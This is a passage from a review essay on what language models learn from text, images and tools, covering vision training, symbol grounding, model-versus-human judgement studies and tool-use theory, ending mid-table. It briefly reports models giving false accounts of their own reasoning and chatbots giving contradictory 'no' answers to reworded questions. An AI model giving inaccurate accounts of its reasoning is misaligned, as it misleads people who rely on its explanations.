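*A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tests this kind of imagination more directly, using short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line in shuffled order. A model had to count each kind of shape from either the finished picture or the list of coordinates. The vision-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral did well with the picture. With only the coordinates, they did far worse, and no better than the text models they came from.

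Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the number of shapes from the models' internal states. The classifiers worked about equally well on the versions with and without vision training, and better than on an untrained network. So the text models had already learned something about the layout of the shapes, and the usual training on images had added nothing measurable.

A different kind of training did help. Singh and colleagues trained a model to produce, from the program alone, the internal states it would have had if it had seen the picture. They never gave it the number of shapes, but it then counted them better from the coordinates, even in drawings more complex than those it had trained on. Images can therefore improve what a model does with text, but the model may need to learn to use what it knows from pictures when there is no picture.

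Vision training does seem to help models answer some text-only questions. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) described scenes in text, such as a dog on a yellow surfboard, and asked models whether there were any mammals. An answer counted only if the model also correctly answered four similar questions about categories that didn't apply. The vision-trained version did better in six of seven model pairs.

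Vision training didn't add knowledge of categories, however. On direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well, and their internal arrangements of categories were nearly the same. Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training helps a model use the knowledge it already has. In the pair they examined most closely, the vision-trained model did best where the members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do. This relationship was much weaker for the text-only model, which suggests that the pictures themselves helped. But the extra training also included many questions about scenes, and practice with these could account for some of the improvement. Qin and colleagues ruled out only the simpler possibility that the models had memorised the answers.

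### Changing only the pictures

Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, removes the extra captions and questions. Bylinina trained small models on about 10 million words, roughly as many as a child hears. Some models started with random numbers for every word, as language models normally do. For the others, Bylinina took each word that labels part of a photograph in a large collection, averaged the output of an image-processing network over all the parts with that label, and used the result as the word's starting vector. This network had never trained on text. Both kinds of model then trained on the same text in the same way.

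The models with a visual start did slightly better on tests of knowledge about objects, but no better on grammar. On a standard test of objects' properties, they scored 1.3 percentage points higher on average, and the gain appeared in all nine versions that Bylinina trained. On a test with pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", they scored between 2.2 and 2.9 points higher, with the largest gain for colour.

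This fits the idea that pictures help with what things look like and little else. Colour is also where people born blind differ most from sighted people. But Bylinina couldn't show that the gain came from the words with pictures. Those words are also the common ones, and once Bylinina allowed for word frequency, pairs with and without pictured words improved by about the same amount (1.2 and 1.0 points). Leading models train on at least a hundred thousand times as much text, so any gain from a visual start might disappear long before their training ends.

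Pictures may matter most when there isn't much text. An earlier network learned to match words with objects from 61 hours of recordings of what one child saw and heard, and *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends the result to recordings from several children. By contrast, Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. The recordings link words directly to things, but the experiments had no text-only version for comparison, so they can't show how much the pictures reduced the need for text.

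*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compares models trained on images of document pages with models trained on text extracted from the same documents. The models trained on images did better on scientific reasoning, with a quarter as many tokens. The comparison is well matched, but the images mostly add layout, diagrams and formulas, which people made to communicate. The result is therefore better evidence that plain text loses part of what people put on paper than that a model needs to see the world.

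Words also carry some information that pictures don't. If a model's vectors capture the analogy that man is to woman as king is to queen, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give a vector close to "queen". *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that for every text model tested, the right answer was among the ten nearest words more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for every vision model. This supports Lupyan et al.'s argument that a vocabulary contains distinctions that are hard to find by looking. The test favours text, though, because it includes analogies such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK, and a photograph of Paris doesn't show that it is a capital.

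### Where a word meets a scene inside a model

Test scores don't show whether a model connects a word with the thing it refers to or has only learned which words occur together. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for this connection inside small networks trained from scratch. They trained the networks mainly on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech. To the network, the "book" in the note "child takes book from mother" and the "book" in the spoken "what's that? a book" had no more in common than "book" and "spoon".

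The networks still learned the connection. They gave the spoken word "book" a higher probability when a scene note mentioned a book than when it mentioned a toy. At first this effect depended mostly on how often the two codes had appeared near each other, but later it kept growing while that frequency explained less of it.

Wu and colleagues traced the connection to the middle of the network, around layers 7 to 9 of 12. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and some heads in these layers carried it from the scene word to the point where the network was about to predict the spoken word. When Wu and colleagues switched these heads off, the network's surprisal at the correct word (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word) rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76.

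This is strong evidence that the heads link words to the scene, but the "scene" was a person's written description, so the network was linking symbols to other symbols. Harnad would say it had learned a bilingual dictionary. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and found similar heads, although the effect was somewhat weaker. In this version, the network does connect a word to something that isn't a word. Whether that counts as reference depends on which philosophical account of reference one accepts.

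*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes experiments that varied a model's training text to find out where its later visual abilities come from. It concludes that text alone gives a model useful expectations about the visual world, and that the reasoning abilities it learns from text carry over to images. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the internal states of two Gemma models contained features that tracked people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses, even though the models' own sensory ratings were poor. But Gemma's training included images, so those features may not have come from text.

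The newest of these experiments tests whether vision-trained models use anything visual when they read plain text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, averaged a model's internal states for text and for images and took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1, along which the states for text and images differ. They then removed that direction from each internal state $h$ while the model answered questions in words:

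$$h \leftarrow h - (h^\top v)\,v$$

Removing directions connected with vision from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images together, lowered its accuracy at following a route described in words by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy at true-or-false logic by 5.6 points. Removing random directions had no such effect. In most of the models tested, accuracy suffered more on spatial problems than on symbolic ones, so these models rely on something connected with vision when they reason about space in words.

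It is less clear where Chameleon's dependence on this direction came from. Zhang and colleagues removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text model with a similar design, and its accuracy on routes fell by only 2 points. They conclude that vision training had introduced the dependence in Chameleon. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch rather than from LLaMA-7B, and a direction in one network needn't correspond to anything in another. The Qwen models are a better comparison because their vision-trained versions were built from the text versions. In the text versions, removing the direction already hurt spatial problems more than symbolic ones, by between 18.5 and about 34 points. Zhang and colleagues say that vision training strengthened a structure that was already there.

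This seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues, who found that vision training gave Qwen no advantage in counting shapes from coordinates. But both results can be right. Zhang and colleagues show that a model gets worse when it loses the direction, not that training on images made it better. The model may have come to rely on the direction for something it could already do equally well without it.

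## Comparisons of model and human judgement

Counting shapes and rating words are quite different from deciding whether an email is rude. Several research groups have tested judgement more directly by comparing models' verdicts on manners, morals, news sources and economic policy with people's. Most of these studies test whether a model's answers match people's. Some also make claims about the model's reasons, which are much harder to test.

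### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each situation received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each situation, and later repeated the test with three newer models.

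| | Average error | People outperformed | People outperformed, using whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column rounds the models' estimates, because people could answer only in whole numbers.

The comparison still favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while each person gave their own. Suppose half the participants rate kissing on a bus 3 and the other half rate it 6. The average is 4.5, so a model that answers 4.5 is exactly right and every participant is 1.5 points out. Even a participant who knew exactly what everyone else thought would score badly if their own rating was far from the average.

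Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what their society accepts, not their own taste. This is partly right, since a person who loves singing on buses may still give it a 2. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), calling the game rigged in favour of humans because human answers define what counts as correct. That is true of people as a group, but the test compares a model with one person at a time, and each person contributes only about a fortieth of the average.

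The paper concludes that models can learn social norms from language alone. Its result doesn't establish this, because the four models, like other leading models, learned from more than text. The result is better evidence about embodiment, since it shows that a system can learn what people think of behaviour on a bus or at a job interview without having been there.

The models made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymn books and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because they did not account for mumbling being the politest way to talk there. Both explanations are guesses. Some mistakes were not shared. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, but the newer models all rated it slightly too high. Still, the models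 tended to be too strict about the same situations, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

### Asking people to estimate the norm too

In a follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people the same task as six models, which was to estimate the American norm for the 555 situations. The models still clearly beat the average person, so their earlier success wasn't just due to people and models having different tasks. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when the question was about a population average.

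Averaging many people's estimates improved them dramatically, however, while averaging several models' estimates hardly helped. The reason is that people make different mistakes and models make similar ones. If $N$ equally accurate judges each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

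In the 2025 study, the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.49. At that correlation, averaging four models reduces the error by about 21%, and no number of models could reduce it by more than 30%. Averaging a hundred people with unrelated errors would reduce the error by 90%. Groups that mixed people and models did best, and *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports the same pattern.

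Because chatbots share mistakes, a user who asks three of them whether a remark was rude and gets the same answer from each learns little more than from asking one. The source of the shared mistakes is less clear. Strimling and colleagues point out that films and books often show couples kissing in cinemas but rarely mention the annoyed person in the row behind. If that is the cause, more text of the same kind won't help, but accounts from people annoyed by the kissing might. They also suggest more broadly that the models need lived experience, but that is only one possible explanation.

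Another mistake, Häggström warns, is to assume that a model that knows the norms will follow them. People break rules they know well. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations of imperial China, which selected officials who could write convincing essays about Confucian ethics but did not necessarily live by it. Rating tasks cannot show how models behave when they act.

### Norms in ninety societies

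Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 situations, each combining one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 settings.

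The models made societies look far too similar. The researchers calculated how widely the average rating for each situation varied across societies, and the models' estimates varied only 43% to 49% as much, depending on the model. The models were also poor at working out which societies were stricter, with an average correlation across societies of only 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey results. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between them, in English or in Arabic.

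The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, and better in general on behaviour that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind. This is plausible, since guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public, but few books mention how people in a particular country feel about someone reading the paper at the table. The explanation is tentative because there were only 15 behaviours, but it fits the idea that a model's judgement is best on matters where people have written down their own.

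When the researchers didn't name a society, all but one of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the other model, the United States came second. However, the ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. On that measure, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies.

The survey samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. That probably isn't the main problem, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Using local languages helped a little. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions failed to bring it out. They also didn't compare the models with people guessing at foreign norms. Most people would probably do badly at that too, since a lifetime of living in Sweden, for example,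 teaches a person very little about manners in Algeria.

### Reliable and unreliable news

Judging a news source requires criteria as well as knowledge of what people think. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the home-page text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess sites on such things as corrections policy and openness about ownership. The models were mostly inexpensive and dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

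The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Their agreement with a second rating organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, often exceeded 90% for sites with high or low credibility, but the models differed from one another on sites in the middle. Llama 4 Maverick classified 77% of those as unreliable, while Gemini's answers were more evenly split.

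Models disagree about sites of medium credibility partly because they can only answer "reliable" or "unreliable". Neither answer is correct for such a site, so two models can differ without either being wrong. Rejecting reliable sites is a more serious failing, but an expert given only the home page might also struggle, because it often doesn't show who owns a site or how it handles corrections.

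The models also showed a political bias that is harder to excuse. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, they wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so models learn to reject legitimate right-leaning outlets that use some of the same vocabulary. They don't take the result as evidence that the models hold partisan views. Still, a person who judged an outlet by its apparent associations in this way would be prejudiced.

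Fifty Italian speakers and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure to judge whether 27 Italian sites were reliable. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and read a site's home page and up to two articles before deciding. The agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. The people matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance. Both groups put factual accuracy first, but the agents also ranked openness about ownership highly, while the people rarely chose it and gave more weight to tone and writing style.

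The agents' criteria were closer to those of professional fact-checkers, while the volunteers' were closer to those of ordinary readers. A model can't match both groups, so "human-like" is an awkward standard. Anyone who wants good advice about news would presumably want the model to match the fact-checkers.

### Whether a model's keywords reveal how it judged

Loru and colleagues think the models may rely on wording where experts apply criteria. Their main evidence is the keywords each model supplied with its verdict. These included "conspiracy", "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites, and "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable ones.

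These keywords are weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict, because they are also model output. A model could list "conspiracy" whether it had carefully assessed a site's record or based its verdict on the word alone. The reasons a model gives can also be false, as with GPT-4's statement that it had seen instruction manuals. Loru and colleagues call the keywords indirect evidence.

A better test would change the input, for example by adding politicians' names to a reliable home page or rewriting a conspiracy site in the sober style of a news agency, and check whether the verdict changed. If the verdict depended on the style and not the content, the claim about wording would be much stronger.

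In the study's one test that changed the input, the models received only a site's web address. Gemini's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. The wording of the page can't explain most of this performance, since the models hadn't seen the page. They had probably instead learned the outlets' reputations from their training text, which may have included the experts' own ratings.

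Relying on reputation isn't obviously a failure of judgement. Most people trust or distrust a newspaper before they open it, and reassessing it from scratch every day would make little sense. But this reliance means that agreement with NewsGuard on well-known sites gives little idea of how a model would judge a new site.

Some descriptions of the study claim more than it found. The paper says that models "may rely on lexical associations", but Sapienza University's press statement, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, presents this as fact. Walter Quattrociocchi, who coordinated the research, writes in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026) that models match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The article describes people checking claims against facts, prior events and experience, but people in the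 experiment relied heavily on tone and style. Nobody measured how they reasoned either.

### Questions on which economists disagree

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tests models on economic policy questions where experts differ. It compares 15 models' answers to 885 propositions with 45,983 responses from a panel of leading economists. Both could choose from five options, ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The models had to answer as an expert economist would, rather than predict the panel's average.

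The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the panel's most common answer 64.6% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45.2% of the time. The economists did so 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models matched the consensus more often than a typical panel member. As with the social norms, this measure partly penalises people for holding their own views. The models also almost never chose "strongly agree", so they rarely matched the panel when that was its most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the most common answer 58.9% of the time but was within one step of it 96.6% of the time.

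The models made larger errors when the economists were more divided. They also did worse on recent questions, but Gürdal and Torul found that about three quarters of this trend disappeared once they accounted for disagreement and uncertainty among the experts. They conclude that contested questions are harder for the models than recent ones.

This finding needs careful interpretation, because the answer scored as correct on a contested question may be one that most of the panel did not choose. If 40% of economists agree with a proposition, 30% are uncertain and 30% disagree, a model that answers "uncertain" is marked wrong, though many people would call that answer wise.

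On the most contested third of the questions, two models gave the same answer 61% of the time, while two economists did so 31% of the time. The models also chose "uncertain" for only about 12.5% of questions, whereas economists chose it in about a quarter of the answers they gave. Someone who consulted several models about a disputed policy would therefore get the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among economists. The use of "uncertain" varied by model, however, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it about a third of the time.

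Gürdal and Torul also looked for a drop in accuracy on questions that appeared after a model's training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about a fifth of a step on the five-option scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's didn't rise. Both are old models, chosen because enough new questions had appeared since their training. The results suggest that Gemini relied partly on published opinions it had memorized, but that a model need not do so, although failing to detect a drop for Claude doesn't prove there was none. Gürdal and Torul's conclusion that models' apparent expertise is "often an illusion" seems too strong on this evidence.

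In medicine, too, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026) found that six models' agreement with experts varied substantially with the kind of document, the criterion and the wording of the instructions. A single agreement figure is therefore not much use for choosing a model for a particular job.

### Moral dilemmas and reworded questions

A good judge shouldn't change a verdict because the same question is worded differently. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two other models meet this standard. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. In the first experiment, the models and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, and 9 conflicts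 between self-interest and the good of a group.

The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. For example, a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", giving opposite advice. People's answers were much more stable. The same biases appeared in a second experiment with 474 new participants and in a third that used everyday quarrels from an online forum.

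The bias towards "no" is the worse of the two. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that one way to decide whether to keep a bias is to see how well it works in practice. An adviser who has heard only one side of a story may be right to recommend waiting. The bias towards "no" has no similar defence, because it produces contradictory recommendations, at least one of which must be wrong.

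Cheung and colleagues' final experiment, the most relevant to learning from language alone, compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version finetuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version that had only been pretrained and one finetuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

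If that's right, the bias toward answering "no" came from the later training and not from learning to predict text. This is a reason to be cautious about using human ratings as a source of judgement, because raters who see one answer at a time can't notice that the model would have given the opposite answer to a reworded question. But the pretrained model's lack of bias doesn't make it a good judge, since a model that answered at random would also show no preference for "no".

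Small changes in format can also undermine comparisons with people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) asked 52 models whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. Larger models came closer to people's preferences, such as saving more lives and putting humans before animals, but updating a model didn't always bring it closer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A study that uses only one set of labels may therefore mistake a bias toward a label for a moral preference. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings on models' moral judgements cannot be relied on.

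### Simulated and real judgement

Some researchers think no amount of agreement would show that a model judges. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest version of this view. Their central argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token according to learned probabilities.
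2. Nothing in this procedure treats a true continuation differently from an equally probable false one.
3. So a model doesn't evaluate anything, and when it gives the answer a good judge would give, that is because probable text happened to match.

The conclusion doesn't follow from how a model chooses among probabilities, because calculating those probabilities could involve weighing evidence or applying a criterion. The network that predicted board-game moves had an internal record of the board, though its output was also just a choice among probable tokens. Training with verifiable rewards also treats correct and incorrect answers differently. Whether a model weighs anything when it judges a news site depends on what happens inside it.

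Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list seven differences between people and models, including perception, experience, motivation and values. Many of these are real. For example, a person, unlike a model, may lose a friend by giving bad advice. If judging requires having something at stake, models don't judge. But that dispute is about how to define judgement, and settling it wouldn't show whether a model's advice is sensible.

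Researchers can test any predictions that follow from the list. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest that a model reading a transcript may treat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral because it can't hear the speaker's voice. But the words alone are a familiar threat that appears in many novels, so a model could learn to recognize it from text. Their argument is stronger for irony and indirect remarks, where tone can reverse the meaning and a transcript may give no sign of the tone.

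Other evidence suggests that models resemble people in how they reach judgements, as well as in what they conclude. In a study described in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, models were more cautious than human jurors about finding defendants guilty, but had some of the same biases. Both were more likely to believe a defendant was guilty when someone had reported the crime sooner. A statistical analysis suggested that, for both, this was partly because earlier reporting made the accusation seem more credible. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and models also both tend to blame driverless cars.

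Shared biases like these are good evidence that the models learned from people, since nobody would design a model to blame driverless cars unfairly. They are weaker evidence that the models reason like people, because a model could learn the bias from thousands of biased verdicts without going through whatever leads a person to each one. The jury analysis has the same weakness as the keywords if it relies on what the models wrote about credibility.

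Tests that change one thing at a time can work better, as with the sofa and the doorway. A model that calls an email rude should revise that judgement if told that the two colleagues always joke like that, but not if the question changes from "Is this rude?" to "Is this polite?". Cheung and colleagues' experiments are closest to the second check, in which only the question changes, and the chatbots they tried often failed it.

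## Theory and experiments on what tools add

Suppose someone asks a language model whether it would be reckless to leave a job and live on savings for a year. Many people have written about doing this, including what they regretted and what they forgot to budget for, so a model trained on text has plenty of relevant evidence. Tools can add to this in four ways. With a spreadsheet, the model can calculate exactly how long the money would last. With a link to the bank, it can look up the person's balance, which no training text contains. With stored notes, it can take into account the leaking roof the person mentioned in March. And if the person agrees to try a smaller budget for a month, the model can set up the transfers and see what happens.

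None of these determines how much risk is too much. If the strongest claim for learning from language is right, the model has already learned how much is too much from text and needs tools only for the particulars of each case. Most research on tools uses mathematics or games, where answers are clearly right or wrong, so it is mainly evidence about whether tools help with the particulars.

### Remembering

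ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that memory can matter a lot, even though it gives a model nothing it hasn't already seen. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. It used two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. One carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, while the other kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

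At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% when it kept its reasoning. The version with the fuller memory still scored 96.7% with effort set to "none", so remembering more helped more than reasoning harder. According to ARC Prize, the notes-only version provides all the information needed to solve each game, so the gap reflects what the model managed to carry over. People play with their memories intact, so the version with the fuller memory is arguably the fairer comparison.

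According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, summaries of a long session can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. In OpenAI's coding software, Astra can therefore search its earlier text as well as its notes. An adviser relying on a summary could likewise overlook the leaking roof when answering the savings question.

### Watching and intervening

Acting lets a learner find out what causes what, which watching often doesn't. Suppose a model reads 200 emails and their replies from an office archive, and half of the emails were sent after the sender made a mistake.

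| | Angry replies to emails with an apology | Angry replies to emails without one |
|---|---|---|
| After a mistake | 32 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| No mistake | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| All emails | 33 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

An apology after a mistake made an angry reply less likely (40% instead of 60%). But people mostly apologise when they have done something wrong, so someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that apologies annoy people.

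An experimenter could avoid this by tossing a coin before each email to decide whether to apologise. Apologies would then be equally common with and without a mistake. In the usual notation, where "do" means that somebody sets a condition instead of just observing it,

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{apology}) = 0.33, \qquad P(\text{angry} \mid do(\text{apology})) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05) = 0.225.$$

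Without an apology, the corresponding figures are 0.16 and 0.325, so the experiment reverses the conclusion.

A reader can get this right without an experiment if the archive records which emails followed a mistake, because the reader can then compare emails sent in similar situations. People also write down what they have learned from experience, including that it's wise to apologise. But when nobody recorded the common cause, a learner that only reads can't find the answer, even with more emails of the same kind.

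Such a learner could still pick up how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues distinguish between learning a causal fact and learning a strategy for finding causal facts. They trained networks on records of an expert's experiments, without letting the networks act. Once allowed to act, the networks used experiments to find causal links that weren't in the records. Language models could also apply such strategies to new cases after seeing a few worked examples, and they did better when the examples included explanations. Ordinary text contains many similar examples, such as troubleshooting advice to unplug one device and see whether a buzzing noise stops.

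This is encouraging for the view that language and tools are enough, because a tool could supply, when the model is used, the experience it lacked in training. But the environments were simple, and Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the approach works in messier ones. They expect that models will develop more robust strategies if they also train by acting.

GPT-6 Astra is a newer example of a model that explores well, though its training wasn't passive because it included reinforcement learning. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage. The result is good evidence that efficient exploration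 doesn't require a body, at least in games with fixed rules and goals. Exploring a colleague's temper is riskier because, unlike in a game, you can't start over after a mistake.

In another test, Astra could also run code. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The test combined computation, memory and action, so the result can't be credited to any one of them.

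### Answers that text alone can't reach

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that tools extend what a model can do. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model alternates between writing text and reading the results of tool calls. Lin and Xu build on a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each of the model's answers during training.

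The theorem concerns a model's support, which is the set of all responses the model has some chance of producing. If $q$ is the model before this training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it, then

$$\text{supp}(\pi_\theta) \subseteq \text{supp}(q).$$

Reward training rewards only responses that the model itself produces, so a response with no chance of appearing can never be rewarded. The training can therefore change the odds of responses the model could already give, but it can't add new ones, a limit that Wu and colleagues call an "invisible leash".

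Taken literally, the theorem excludes almost nothing, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to practically every string of tokens. In practice, training is limited by which solutions the model samples. If a correct solution has a probability of 1 in 50, a batch of eight attempts includes it about 15% of the time, and training can build on it. If the probability is 1 in a million, the solution will almost never appear during training.

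Lin and Xu therefore count only responses with a probability of at least some threshold $\varepsilon$. They claim that for some problems and some threshold, a model with a tool has all the responses that the text-only model has, and more. The proof that it has more goes like this:

1. Take an idealised function $H$ that assigns every input a random string of $m$ bits, and always the same string for the same input.
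2. Set a problem whose solution has to include $H(x)$.
3. A model with a tool for $H$ can get the string with one call.
4. A text-only model can only guess, and it guesses right with probability $2^{-m}$.
5. If the rest of the solution is equally likely for both models, then

$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

where $y^*$ is the full solution. When $m$ is large enough, a threshold fits between the two probabilities.

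With $m = 20$ there are 1,048,576 possible strings. Suppose the model with the tool completes the solution half the time. The text-only model then completes it about once in 2.1 million attempts, and even with 256 attempts its chance of at least one success is only about 1 in 8,192. Any threshold between the two models' success probabilities, such as 0.01, separates them.

This theorem is about missing information, because nobody can reason their way to the output of a random function. However clever the model is, it has to get that output from outside, as it would the reading of a thermometer in Paris. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, external memory and environments in which an agent acts. In this argument, a robot's surroundings are one more source of results that the model couldn't have guessed, so a body has no special role.

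The proof assumes that the model calls the right tool with the right input and reads the result correctly. $p_{\text{tool}}$ covers all of this, and Lin and Xu assume it is large enough. The tool is also correct by definition. These are big assumptions for the savings question, where the model has to realise that it should check the balance and must pick the right account.

The other half of the proof, which is supposed to show that adding a tool loses nothing, also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model can always choose not to use its tool. This shows that every text-only response keeps some probability, but not that it stays above the threshold. If a response had a probability of 0.012 and the model now uses the tool in half its attempts, the probability drops to 0.006, which is below the threshold of 0.01. The tool still adds answers, but it may also cause others to fall below the threshold.

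According to *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), enabling tools can lower the scores of strong reasoning models even when they make almost no tool calls. This may be because merely describing the tools changes how a model approaches a problem.

### Short programs and long sums

Unlike a random function, a real computation could in principle be written out step by step by a text-only model, but Lin and Xu argue that this takes far more tokens than writing a program. A program that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out the same checks in words, at ten tokens each, would take 100 million tokens. Their experiments allowed responses of at most 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 such checks.

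Whatever the limit on length, the written steps no longer fit once the problem is large enough. The program stays the same length because only a number in it changes. Lin and Xu conclude that some strategies are feasible only with tools.

This argument is convincing about individual strategies, but a problem may have more than one. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million one at a time takes 10 million steps, but a text-only model that knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ can find the total in a single line. The benefit of a tool also depends on where the data is. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which has a million coefficients. The tool helps a great deal if the coefficients are in a file that the program can open, but if they are in the question itself, both models may run out of context before they start solving it.

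Few everyday judgements need millions of steps, but some need more than anyone would want to write out. For example, finding a day in July or August that suits forty relatives could take up to 2,480 checks. A tool can run these checks, but they don't determine whether it would be kind to hold the party on the day that suits everyone except the grandmother.

### One model with and without Python

Lin and Xu tested their ideas on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it a Python interpreter and trained it with rewards for correct answers on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with Qwen3-8B working in text alone. Both models attempted the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and the 512 hardest automatically markable problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

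The measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

| | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
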